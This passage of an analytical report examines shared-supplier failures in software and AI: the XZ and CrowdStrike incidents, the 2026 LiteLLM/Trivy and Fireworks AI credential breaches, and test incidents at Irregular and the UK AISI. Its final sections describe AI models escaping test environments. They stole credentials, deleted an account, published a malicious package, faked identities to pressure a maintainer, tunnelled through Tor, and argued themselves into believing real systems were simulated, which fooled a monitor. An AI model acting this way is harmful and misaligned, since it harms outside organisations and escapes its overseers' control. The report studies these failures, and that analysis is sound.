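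The Linux distributions' staged releases probably limited the harm from XZ. Debian puts new versions into "unstable" and "testing" branches before a stable release, and Freund found that the backdoor had mostly reached pre-release systems. The attacker seems to have understood this obstacle, because Jia Tan emailed a Fedora developer about adopting the new version and asked Ubuntu to take it, while another suspicious account pressed Debian to update. Staged releases only help if someone notices the fault before the last stage, which is easy with a crash, but a quieter backdoor could have passed through every stage.

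Microsoft is also building a way for security products to run outside the kernel. Windows could then keep running if a security program crashed, which would limit the damage from an error without delaying any update. Meyers told the House that securing Windows without any kernel access would be very difficult, so some of the risk may remain.

### Pinned versions

An organisation pins a program when it stays on one version until it decides to change. Anyone who had pinned XZ to a version from before February 2024 avoided the backdoor. Falcon's customers thought they had a similar option, but their setting covered only the program, so it did not stop the data update that crashed it.

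Pinning a version also keeps its faults in place. In January 2003, the Slammer worm spread through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier, because many users had not installed the fix. An older version may also be untrustworthy. When Debian withdrew the backdoored XZ, it went back to version 5.4.5, which Jia Tan had probably produced too, since the last release Collin published was 5.4.1.

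### Reproducible builds

Developers write source code, and a build process turns it into the program that computers run. A build is reproducible if the same source produces the same program every time, bit for bit. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb, 2021) explains that several independent builders can then compare their results. If an attacker has tampered with one builder's machine, its output will differ from the others'.

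This check would have missed the XZ backdoor if every builder had started from the same poisoned release archive, because the builds would have matched and all contained the backdoor. Comparing a build from the archive with one from the public repository would have been more useful, because the repository lacked the instructions that activated the backdoor. Arch began building XZ from the repository on the day of Freund's warning. An attacker could respond by putting those instructions in the repository, but reviewers would then have a better chance of seeing them. Comparing builds would not have helped with Falcon, because the faulty file was the one CrowdStrike meant to send.

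Reproducibility takes work because developers have to remove anything that varies between builds. A distribution that waits for independent builders to agree also delays urgent fixes. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* recommends a further safeguard, requiring several people to review each change so that no maintainer has to be trusted alone. XZ would have needed more reviewers, but the project struggled to keep even one active, and Jia Tan gained control by offering to do that work.

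### The argument over monoculture

The dispute over how much organisations should rely on the same software predates both incidents. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance endangered society. Windows made up 94% of the operating systems sold to US consumers in 2002, so a worm that could infect one computer could infect nearly all of them. The report argued that spare computers protect against random faults but not against an attack that can reach every spare. It proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government. Its publisher was a trade association that had opposed Microsoft during the company's antitrust case, though the report stated that the views were the authors' own.

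The CrowdStrike outage supports their reasoning but complicates the proposed limit. It affected less than 1% of Windows machines, so a regulator who measured Falcon's share of all computers would have seen no monoculture. Yet Falcon's customers included about 60% of the 500 largest US companies.

In *Monoculture*, a published exchange from 2003, Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer that diversity has a cost. Firms standardise to save on buying, running and maintaining their systems, and each additional platform may need its own version of a firm's custom software. Airlines limit the number of aircraft types they fly for similar reasons, even though a design defect could ground a whole fleet. Aucsmith added that computers already had diverse defences, such as antivirus software and firewalls. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 weakens that last point, because the product that so many firms shared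 was one of the defences.

Bruce Schneier co-wrote the 2003 report but later found flaws in its argument. His *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) points out that computers with the same operating system still have different settings and protections, which is one reason worms don't infect them all. It also argues that experts can secure one system better than less expert staff can secure two, and that two systems give an attacker more ways in. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) favours a compromise in which everyone uses the same software but each copy varies automatically. This variation can hinder attacks that need every copy to be identical, but it would not remove a backdoor built in by the program's maintainer.

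Whether two products are safer than one depends partly on the harm. Suppose each of two security products has a 5% chance a year of a serious fault, and the faults are independent. A firm can install one product on all its computers or each product on half of them:

| Chance in a year | One product | Two products, half the computers each |
|---|---|---|
| Faults affect every computer | 5% | 0.25% |
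| A fault affects exactly half | 0% | 9.5% |
| At least one product has a fault | 5% | 9.75% |

The average share of computers affected is 5% whether an organization uses one product or two. A hospital that can manage with half its computers would prefer two, because a complete outage becomes 20 times less likely. A firm that would suffer badly from a single break-in might prefer one, because with two products an intruder needs to find a fault in only one of them.

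Deployers of AI filters face a similar choice. A deployer that splits its requests between two suppliers can keep half its service running when one supplier has an outage, but an attacker whose request reaches the weaker filter has to defeat only that one. If every request goes through both filters, the attacker has to defeat both, but an outage at either supplier stops the whole service unless the deployer lets requests through with only one check.

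## LiteLLM and Fireworks AI in 2026: one compromised supplier, many customers

Companies that use AI give their suppliers credentials, the keys and passwords that let one computer system into another. A valid credential often works the same whether its owner or a thief uses it. In two publicly documented cases in 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to move from one organisation to another. One began with Trivy, a security scanner, and ended with Meta pausing its work with a supplier of training data. The other began at Fireworks AI, which hosts AI models, and reached the ride-hailing company Uber, the programming tool Cursor and the workplace software company Notion.

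### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security, scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many developers run it automatically whenever they build a new version of their own program. Attackers first broke into the Trivy project in late February 2026. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, the project replaced its credentials after disclosing the attack on 1 March but did not cancel all the old ones at once. For a few days, an attacker with one working credential could have copied the new ones as they appeared.

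On 19 March, attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also changed 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy in automated builds, so they pointed to code that steals credentials. A developer who asked for an older version by its label therefore got the malicious code too.

The security company StepSecurity soon published an analysis of the malicious release. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, relied on this analysis for its own response. The foundation reported in its *Initial Report on Trivy Security Incident* that a small number of its projects ran the affected component, and that it had agreed to disable a group of outside tools it previously allowed.

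LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to AI models, also ran Trivy in its build process. The malicious scanner could read the credential for publishing new versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Attackers published a malicious version there on 24 March at 10:39 UTC, and a second one soon afterwards. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the compromise is believed to have come from Trivy.

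LiteLLM had five days to replace that credential. On 23 March, a member of a security mailing list publicly warned that the Trivy attack was still going on and seemed to be growing. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, replied a day later that the attackers had apparently used Trivy to compromise other software as well. Aqua published its first advisories quickly, but the blogger Robert puts the first usefully detailed account 13 days after the attack, eight days too late for LiteLLM.

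LiteLLM had added the scanner to make its releases safer, and Falcon's customers had also installed Falcon for security. Both tools had enough access to do serious damage when they failed. LiteLLM also held security certificates, but they did not stop the attack.

### Why LiteLLM holds so many keys

OpenAI, Anthropic and other model providers each have their own request format and issue customers secret keys that identify the customer and determine who pays. LiteLLM lets an application use one format for all of them, translates each request and attaches the right key. Many firms run it as a gateway, a central server through which all their applications reach AI models, to make it easier to track spending and change models. The gateway then holds a key for every provider the firm uses. Such gateways may also hold or reach credentials for databases, cloud accounts and internal applications,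 as CX Today's *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach* (2026) points out.

A gateway such as LiteLLM can undo some of the independence a deployer gets from using several developers. Suppose a deployer pays Anthropic for a model that answers customers and OpenAI for another that checks the answers. The two companies train and host their models separately, but if both models' traffic passes through LiteLLM, an attacker who controls LiteLLM can steal the API keys for both, and could in principle change an answer after the checker has approved it. According to Fortune (2026), the hacking group TeamPCP designed the code used in the March 2026 attack to harvest credentials and spread widely.

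### A warning sent to PyPI

FutureSearch, an AI company, says it was the first to report the malicious code to PyPI. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM, which blocked downloads. A public report on LiteLLM's own GitHub page was less effective because, by 13:03 UTC, someone using the owner's account had closed it as "not planned" and hundreds of bots were flooding the discussion with spam. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the author's accounts.

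In the XZ attack, warnings also went to a project that the attacker controlled. LiteLLM's users were better protected because a separate organisation runs PyPI and could block the download without the project's consent. Whoever held LiteLLM's credentials could publish new versions and silence complaints on GitHub, but could not lift PyPI's quarantine.

### How long the exposure lasted

Published accounts of how long the malicious LiteLLM packages were available range from 40 minutes to more than five hours, partly because they measure different things. LiteLLM counts about 40 minutes, ending when PyPI quarantined the packages. *Security Townhall Updates*, by Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, gives the same figure and adds that PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00 UTC. The security company Integrity360 treats the whole period until about 16:00 as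 risky. Some accounts give about three hours, probably because they confuse LiteLLM with Trivy, whose first malicious release was available for about that long according to batch12's *Trivy Security Tool Supply Chain Compromised by Threat Actor in March 2026*.

| Malicious software | Period counted | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy, first malicious release | From 19 March until removal | About 3 hours |
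| Trivy's component for automated builds | From 19 March until repair | About 12 hours |
| Trivy images on Docker Hub | 19 March, 18:24, to 23 March, 01:36 | About 79 hours |
| LiteLLM, until quarantine | 24 March, from 10:39 | About 40 minutes |
| LiteLLM, until deletion | 24 March, 10:39 to 16:00 | About 5 hours 20 minutes |

Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) gives the period for Docker Hub, another public store. For LiteLLM, the best estimate is that the malicious versions could be downloaded from PyPI for 40 minutes. A company checking its own records has good reason to use the longer period, since checking too much only means some extra work. Neither figure covers how long the code kept running. In one of the two versions, it started whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one unrelated to LiteLLM.

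Forty minutes was long enough for the malicious code to reach many organisations. The security firm Snyk says LiteLLM is downloaded millions of times a day. Two million downloads a day, spread evenly, would be about 56,000 in 40 minutes. If only one in ten fetched the newest version, about 5,600 copies of the malicious code would have gone out. One company can account for many downloads, often because its automated builds fetch LiteLLM for another program that needs it.

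The August reports of more than 2,500 affected companies are therefore plausible as a count of organisations that the attack could have harmed. CX Today, which quotes the security firm CloudSEK, writes of "potential exposure". A company whose keys were on an infected machine counts as exposed even if it replaced them before anyone used them. Attackers may have taken data from far fewer companies.

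### Mercor and the AI developers

The best-known victim was Mercor, which recruits specialists to write and grade training material for several AI developers. By 2 April, Mercor had told Fortune that it would devote the resources needed to resolve the matter and stay in direct contact with its customers and contractors. Meta paused its work with Mercor.

Stopping work with a breached supplier protects data the customer has not yet sent, but not data the supplier already holds. The breach also mattered to more than one developer because Mercor produced training material for competitors, and a firm in that position can learn what each of them is trying to teach its models. Those developers guard their own networks separately, but none of their defences covered Mercor's copy of the data.

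By then the attack had passed through four organisations linked by ordinary supplier relationships. LiteLLM trusted Trivy to scan its code, Mercor trusted LiteLLM to handle its requests to AI models, and Meta trusted Mercor with its training work.

### Two intrusions at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs open models, which anyone can download, for more than 10,000 customers who don't want to manage the computers themselves. On 6 October 2026, it found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had reached the settings for customers' evaluation jobs, where some customers had stored keys and tokens for other services.

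Fireworks said at first that it had no evidence of access to customers' datasets or models. By 9 November, after an investigation with the security company Unit 42, it reported that the intruder had taken account and billing information and, from a limited number of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete models. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) also describes a second intrusion, in which Fireworks was itself the customer of a compromised supplier. On 23 October, attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines. A day later, they used that access to reach the machines and take more customer data.

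Fireworks blames a criminal group that resells stolen access to language models, a business known as LLMjacking. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) notes that this attribution is Fireworks's own claim. Fireworks has not explained how its internal credentials were first stolen.

Three customers then disclosed incidents that they traced to Fireworks:

| Customer | When attackers got the data | How the customer found out | What the attackers got |
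|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 7 October | Fireworks told it on 9 October | Drivers' licence details |
| Cursor | No date given | Its own monitoring | Records of coding sessions, credentials, some support and business data |
| Notion | No date given | Fireworks told it on 2, 6 and 8 November | Transcripts of AI chats |

The dates in Uber's row come from its notices to US state authorities, which David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, compares with the other companies' statements. David finds that no public statement confirms a single intrusion behind all three. Uber's loss came a day after Fireworks discovered the first misuse. Notion's loss could have come from either intrusion or both.

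### Why Uber's alerts stayed silent

Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to work in and stored drivers' licence data there. The attacker entered it with Fireworks's valid credentials, and Uber's alerts did not fire, probably because Uber had authorised this kind of access. An alert for failed logins or unknown accounts is not triggered when someone uses a known supplier's account to read data that the supplier is allowed to read.

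A useful alert on a supplier's access needs more information than the login itself, such as the network the request came from or a sudden rise in the amount of data read. Suppose Fireworks read 10,000 records a day for legitimate work and the attacker read 100. If every read triggered an alert, 99% of the alerts would be false alarms, and the staff would soon ignore them.

Fireworks found the misuse on 6 October and began containing it. The attacker read Uber's data on 7 October, and Fireworks notified Uber on 9 October. Uber closed the connection when the warning came, and could have done so before the theft if Fireworks had warned all its customers immediately. Fireworks may not yet have known which customers were at risk, but a customer can suspend a supplier's credentials as a precaution, and a day without Fireworks would probably have harmed Uber less than the breach.

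State filings had listed about 7,870 people in three states by mid-November, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers*. Uber had not given a total. It said it had found no misuse of the data, and it offered the drivers free credit monitoring.

### The keys inside Cursor's data

Cursor makes a program in which AI agents write code. It had given Fireworks a read-only key to a storage area containing records of these agents' work, mostly from 2025, that Cursor was allowed to use for training models. An attacker obtained the key from Fireworks and copied the records.

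This restriction failed to contain the damage because some of the records contained other credentials, a few of which Cursor had missed when it tried to remove them before sharing the data. With those credentials, the attacker got into several online services that Cursor's staff used, and from there reached archived source code, customer support conversations and more credentials. One of these additional credentials gave access to the store where Cursor's users download extensions. On 29 October, the attacker placed a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the store, and it stayed there for about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users may have received it.

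Cursor reports in *An update on our recent security incident* that its own monitoring identified the intrusion, but does not specify which step triggered the alert. Cursor cancelled the key it had issued to Fireworks, but by the time of the malicious extension the attacker had collected other keys and no longer needed that one. Cursor reports that it blocked the last known activity on 1 November. Where possible, it has since limited the networks from which its suppliers' credentials work, so a thief who copied such a key would also have to operate from the supplier's own computers.

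Anthropic's users were at risk because they trusted its name on the malicious extension, which a different company had published and delivered. The attacker did not use any flaw in Anthropic's product and could reach those users without passing through any of Anthropic's own safeguards.

### The data Notion expected Fireworks to delete

Notion used Fireworks to sort customers' AI chats by topic for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their staff use AI. Fireworks had promised by contract not to keep the data. KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) quotes Notion as admitting it learned during its investigation that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used."

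Fireworks says that its main service for running models keeps no data by default and was not affected by the attack. Both statements could be true if Notion's sorting jobs ran through a different product. Either way, a contract gives a customer grounds to complain after a breach, but it does not delete the data, and Notion had apparently not discovered the stored chats before the attackers copied them.

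Notion also relied on Fireworks for information about the breach. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks reported on 2 November that attackers had accessed a small dataset, which turned out to contain only artificial test data. Notion still disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted everything it had at Fireworks on 4 November. Fireworks warned on 6 November that customer data might be involved and confirmed this on 8 November. Notion was right not to treat the first message as an all-clear, but disconnecting could not undo the theft, and the final confirmation came 15 days after the second intrusion.

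Attackers stole data from less than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most of the stolen chats weren't labeled with their author, but a chat can still contain a client's name or a password. On 17 November, *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) reported that Notion had also found exposed keys to other companies' services. If any of those keys still worked, the attackers could have used them to reach more systems, as they did at Cursor.

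### Common cause and cascade in the same incident

A supplier's breach can be a common cause of failure, because one fault exposes all of the supplier's customers. The same breach can also start a cascade for each customer, because the supplier's failure to protect a key makes that customer's access control fail next.

| Link | Common cause | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy to LiteLLM | Other projects ran the same scanner | The scanner exposed the credential that protected LiteLLM's releases |
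| LiteLLM to Mercor | Thousands of organisations installed the same program | Malicious code ran inside Mercor's defences |
| Mercor to AI developers | Several developers used one supplier of training data | None known: no developer has reported an intrusion into its own systems |
| Cloud provider to Fireworks | None known | The provider's breach opened Fireworks's research machines |
| Fireworks to Uber, Cursor and Notion | All three gave data to one supplier | Stolen credentials opened Uber's and Cursor's storage; Notion's data was already at Fireworks |
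| Cursor's records to its users | One store served many users | Each stolen credential led to the next |

Fireworks counts as a common cause even if separate intrusions hit the three customers, because all three relied on it. The remedy still depends on the number of intrusions. If one stolen credential led to all three losses, Fireworks could have prevented them by protecting that credential better. If there were several intrusions, Fireworks would need to make broader changes, and customers who returned after the first repair would not be safe.

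Adding a second supplier does little to limit a cascade if the customer gives both suppliers powerful keys. Cursor would have lost much less with the same supplier and cleaner data.

### Observers who see several customers

Someone who sees many customers may spot an attack that looks normal to each of them. Qubole, a company that processes data in its customers' cloud accounts, was breached in the same month as Fireworks. Between 14 and 26 October, an attacker used Qubole's credentials to enter accounts that customers had set up to trust it. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes how the security company Sentra noticed suspicious activity at several of its own customers, recognised a wider attack and alerted another security company, Wiz. One customer might have dismissed an odd request as Qubole's routine work, but that explanation was less plausible when the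 same oddity appeared at several customers.

Customers can also discover that a key was stolen by noticing unusual usage. Braintrust, which helps companies test AI applications, suffered a breach in May 2026 that probably exposed its customers' keys to AI models. SecurityWeek reports one confirmed victim and three other customers who saw suspicious jumps in their use of AI models. Reselling access to models leaves this kind of trace because the usage is added to someone's bill, whereas only copying data, as at Uber, does not.

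### Customers who escaped

Most of the customers who escaped did so without noticing the attack. Anyone who ran LiteLLM from its official ready-made package, or used its hosted service, was locked to an earlier version and never downloaded the malicious ones. Cursor users who had turned on Privacy Mode had no records in the shared storage. The attacker got records of fewer than 0.05% of the other users, because Cursor had shared only a limited sample. The stolen credentials also did not work on the separate system Cursor used to ship its main program, so the attacker could tamper with one extension but not with Cursor itself. The attacker did not get the card numbers of Fireworks's customers, because Fireworks had never stored them.

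These measures limit what a stolen credential can reach, so they work even when no one can tell a thief from a legitimate user. But Privacy Mode leaves Cursor with less training data, and Notion has had to switch off Insights, the feature it kept the chats for.

Each key a firm gives a supplier also gives attackers another way in. Suppose a firm has a 2% chance a year of a breach in its own systems and gives working keys to ten suppliers, each with a 2% chance a year of losing them. If these breaches are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20%. An attacker needs to breach only the weakest supplier, and the firm's own security staff can do little to prevent that.

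The suppliers' breaches are unlikely to be independent, either. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, list at least nine such platforms, including Fireworks, that disclosed incidents in October 2026, and they added three more in the first days of November. They describe a series of attacks that used AI agents and aimed to gain access to language models. What these platforms stored was enough to attract the same kind of attacker, even to companies with nothing else in common. When suppliers' breaches coincide, a firm may go longer without any breach but lose several keys in the same month.

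## Irregular in 2026: one test contractor, four AI developers

Competing AI developers can also share a tester. Irregular, a company with offices in Israel and the United States, tests models for several developers before release to see how well they can hack. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during its tests. The computers and network used for the tests had an internet connection that the models were not supposed to have.

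### Why developers hire outside testers

A developer needs to know what a model can do before deciding which safeguards to release with it. Testers often measure hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a computer on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), outside firms provide independent assessments and more varied scenarios than the company could build alone.

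One of Irregular's scenarios tested whether a model could help a malicious employee access sensitive data in a company's database. Such a scenario requires a simulated company network, and AI developers want results quickly. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours for thousands of simulations.

Testers usually switch off the classifiers that block misuse, because the exercise looks like misuse. Anthropic later ran Fable 5's classifiers over records of three of the incidents, and they flagged each one within the first 7,000 tokens (word fragments), probably because the instructions describe an attack. With the classifiers on, a test would end almost immediately, and the developer would not learn what the model could do for an attacker who got past them. Claude kept its safety training in Irregular's tests, but without the other layers, preventing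 harm depended mainly on keeping the tests off the internet.

### How the models reached real organisations

Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but Claude could reach machines that were online. In one scenario, Irregular also gave the fictional target a name that matched a real internet domain, so a model that failed to break into the simulated company could find the real one and attack it.

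Nobody noticed the incidents until July. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face. That separate event prompted Anthropic to start checking its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By 24 July, it had found three incidents, involving six runs, among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access, or about one run in 23,500.

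In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company that shared the fictional target's name. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In at least one run, it deleted a user's account. In the fifth run, an internal research model lost its simulated target because the machine was set to shut down after 24 hours. The model then scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application.

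Claude Mythos 5 caused the remaining incident. A document in its scenario contained instructions for employees to install a Python package that did not exist, so Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, which had also distributed the compromised LiteLLM. It needed an email address to open an account, but the email providers it tried required a phone number. After failing to find money for one, it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It then published the package, which fifteen real systems installed.

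Anthropic's first search had missed some transcripts. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

| Developer and model | When it happened | Disclosed | What the model reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, research model | April or later | 30 July | Three organisations |
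| OpenAI: model not named | No date given | 4 August | A real website |
| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | No date given | 5 August | One outside company |
| Anthropic: early Opus 4.6 | January | 9 September | A third party's system |
| Google: Gemini | May | 18 September | Three companies |

Only Google's incident is dated to May, though some press reports give that date for all of them. Anthropic's first report gave April as the earliest date, but the fourth incident moved the start back to January. In its written reasoning, the research model mentions seeing the date June 2026 on the systems around it. The incidents with known dates therefore run from January to about June, and OpenAI's and Meta's could fall inside or outside that period.

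Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI two days later, according to OpenAI (2026), and says it had notified all the relevant developers by the end of the month. Google confirmed its incidents about seven weeks later, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. In its account published in August, Irregular says it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly, although Google had not yet done so.

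### Setup, checks and logs

Irregular normally checks that a fictional company's name does not match a real company or website. This time it missed a little-known domain, and it attributes the miss to human oversight. It also warns that someone can register a matching domain after a scenario is finished. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objects that Irregular never settles on one cause. Among other remedies, Irregular proposes rechecking names before each test, but this would help only if the domain was registered after the scenario was finished. The matching name would have done no harm on a sealed network.

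The developers could have tested the connection themselves before the runs began. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites an unnamed source who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If two companies share responsibility for controlling internet access and each expects the other to do it, the check may never happen.

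Someone reading the logs could still have caught the attacks. Irregular argues that this is hard because the logs of a hacking test are full of legitimate hacking moves, which ordinary monitoring tools flag along with the dangerous ones. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec replied that a testing company should have solved this problem before selling the service.

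Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of such transcripts afterwards. If it had picked 1% of the 141,006 runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. A 10% sample would have raised the chance to 47%. A reviewer who read one of the six would still have had to recognise that one of the many attacks in the transcript had a real victim.

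### The models' own judgement

A model can prevent harm by stopping when it notices that a target is real, but the models did not all do so. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise and carried on. The research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name. According to Google, Gemini also stopped once it determined that its targets were real. By then it had entered three systems, one by guessing passwords and two by using credentials from public repositories.

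Early on, Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, where publishing the package would be wrong, but then convinced itself that it wasn't. One reason was that the systems showed the year 2026, which it took as proof that they were staged. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly made that judgment in its reasoning after only about 1 in 100 actions.

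Telling the model that it had no internet access probably made this worse. The setup error exposed outside organisations and also made the developer's own prompt false, which gave the model a reason to dismiss what it saw. The failure thus cascaded from the first safeguard to the fourth. But the false prompt only partly explains what the model did. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from points before the attack and added evidence that the systems were real, the model mentioned that possibility more often but was about as likely to go ahead. It abandoned the plan to upload to the real PyPI only when the evidence was unambiguous.

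A developer also cannot assume that a model that stopped once will stop again. When Anthropic replayed the research model from the point where it had recognised the real company, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays. Reminding Mythos 5 to attack only the systems named in the task stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before the next action, and 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier.

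In the January incident, the early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a mistake in Anthropic's test software kept the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and by the end it was inside someone else's system.

Anthropic also tested whether two of its monitors would have caught the runs. One, auto mode, checks each action in products such as Claude Code before it happens. The other reads transcripts afterwards.

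| Run | Actions auto mode would block | Later monitor, given the model's reasoning | Later monitor, without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags about 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flags about 50% during the attack | Not reported |
| Research model | 7% | Catches the incident | Flags nothing |

The later monitor, which uses Claude Opus 4.8, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted Mythos 5's argument that everything was simulated. With the model's reasoning removed from its input, the monitor catches that incident but misses the research model's, which it had caught only because the research model had written down the harm it caused. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught all three incidents, though probably with more false alarms.

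### What the affected organisations noticed

The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Inside the company with the unlucky name, Opus 4.7 found user accounts such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI runs had left behind. Irregular confirms that different models attacked the same domain, so the company had probably suffered several break-ins without detecting any.

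Irregular notes that the site lacked several common security practices, which is why most leading models could exploit it easily. An organisation with weak protection is more likely to suffer a break-in and less likely to have someone watching for one, so the victim's own detection is a poor last line of defence.

PyPI's own security systems did better, automatically removing the malicious package in less than an hour without a report from Anthropic or Irregular. They could do this because they examined the package itself, so the model's assumption that it was in a simulation did not affect the result.

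By then 15 systems had run the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to look for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. As with Trivy, a tool for finding dangerous software gave the attacker a way in. The other 14 have no known losses, so testing packages in isolation seems to have mostly worked.

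### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs its own tests on its own computers, had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

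In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The attacker behind the XZ backdoor had apparently used the same tactic, but this time the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on someone's vigilance.

AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, when its monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped the runs within an hour. It may have helped that AISI had not built this monitoring to watch AI tests, because hacking attempts are normal in a hacking test, but data leaving through Tor is odd whatever the task. The detection was also partly luck, since the agent had used Tor only to get round restrictions on GitHub, and a less conspicuous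 route might not have triggered the alert.

| | Irregular's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the environment | Irregular | AISI |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Limits in the prompt | A false statement that there was no access | Some systems off limits, but no rules for using the internet |
| Misuse classifiers | Off | Off |
| Who noticed | Anthropic, in a later review | AISI's security team |
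| Time to discovery | Up to about seven months | Up to three days |

The comparison helps separate the risks of a shared supplier from those of a shared practice. AISI did not depend on Irregular's network or its choice of names, so a developer that moved its tests from Irregular to AISI would have avoided both errors. But AISI also tested capable models with the classifiers off, the internet open and no monitor able to stop a run, a configuration it describes as common practice in the field. Developers that hired a second contractor with the same practice would still have been exposed to the same kind of incident.

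Difficult or impossible tasks were another common factor. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. Several of Irregular's runs went wrong after the model had lost its target or failed to break into it.

The two cases also share a model, so practice can't explain everything. Mythos 5 acted outside the rules in nine of its 43 runs at AISI (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of 44. Some of those five may have broken no rules only because they were less capable. The models weren't fully separate from each other either, because one agent's misconduct made another's easier when GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that a different developer's agent had left in public.

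### One supplier's error or four losses of control

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, offers two readings of the Irregular incidents. They are a warning about what AI can do if four developers separately lost control of their models, but mainly a lesson in managing suppliers if one supplier left a connection open. Irregular favours the second reading and says the developers' disclosures all refer to one issue from a single evaluation scenario.

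The open connection explains why four competitors had such similar incidents within months of each other. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened on a properly isolated network. Meta also blamed the contractor. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who attributed the model's access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular".

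Irregular's claim of a single scenario is consistent with the matching name, but Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios, and the models got online by different routes. Woodward makes the broader point that separate incidents can share one root cause. Irregular has not said how many incidents there were in total.

An open connection also doesn't force a model to attack anyone. Irregular reports that most runs stayed inside the simulation. Anthropic later ran eight of its models through a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. The share of runs with a severely harmful action ranged from 12% for Sonnet 5 to 82% for Mythos 5. Since every model faced the same kind of situation, the gap must come largely from the models. In the actual incidents, Anthropic found biased reasoning and recklessness but no sign that Claude was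 pursuing goals of its own or hiding what it did, so "loss of control" would overstate what happened.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it withdrew that judgement because it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Google does not consider Gemini's behaviour misaligned, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), but has not published a comparable analysis.

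The best reading combines the two. Irregular's network was a common cause that removed the same safeguard from four developers at once, and the models' judgement, a further safeguard, was too weak to make up for it. The developers were also partly responsible, since they had switched off the other layers and had not verified the one that remained. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) made a similar point to Meta, asking about its own containment, anomaly detection and decisions to reduce guardrails during tests.

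### The case for a specialised contractor

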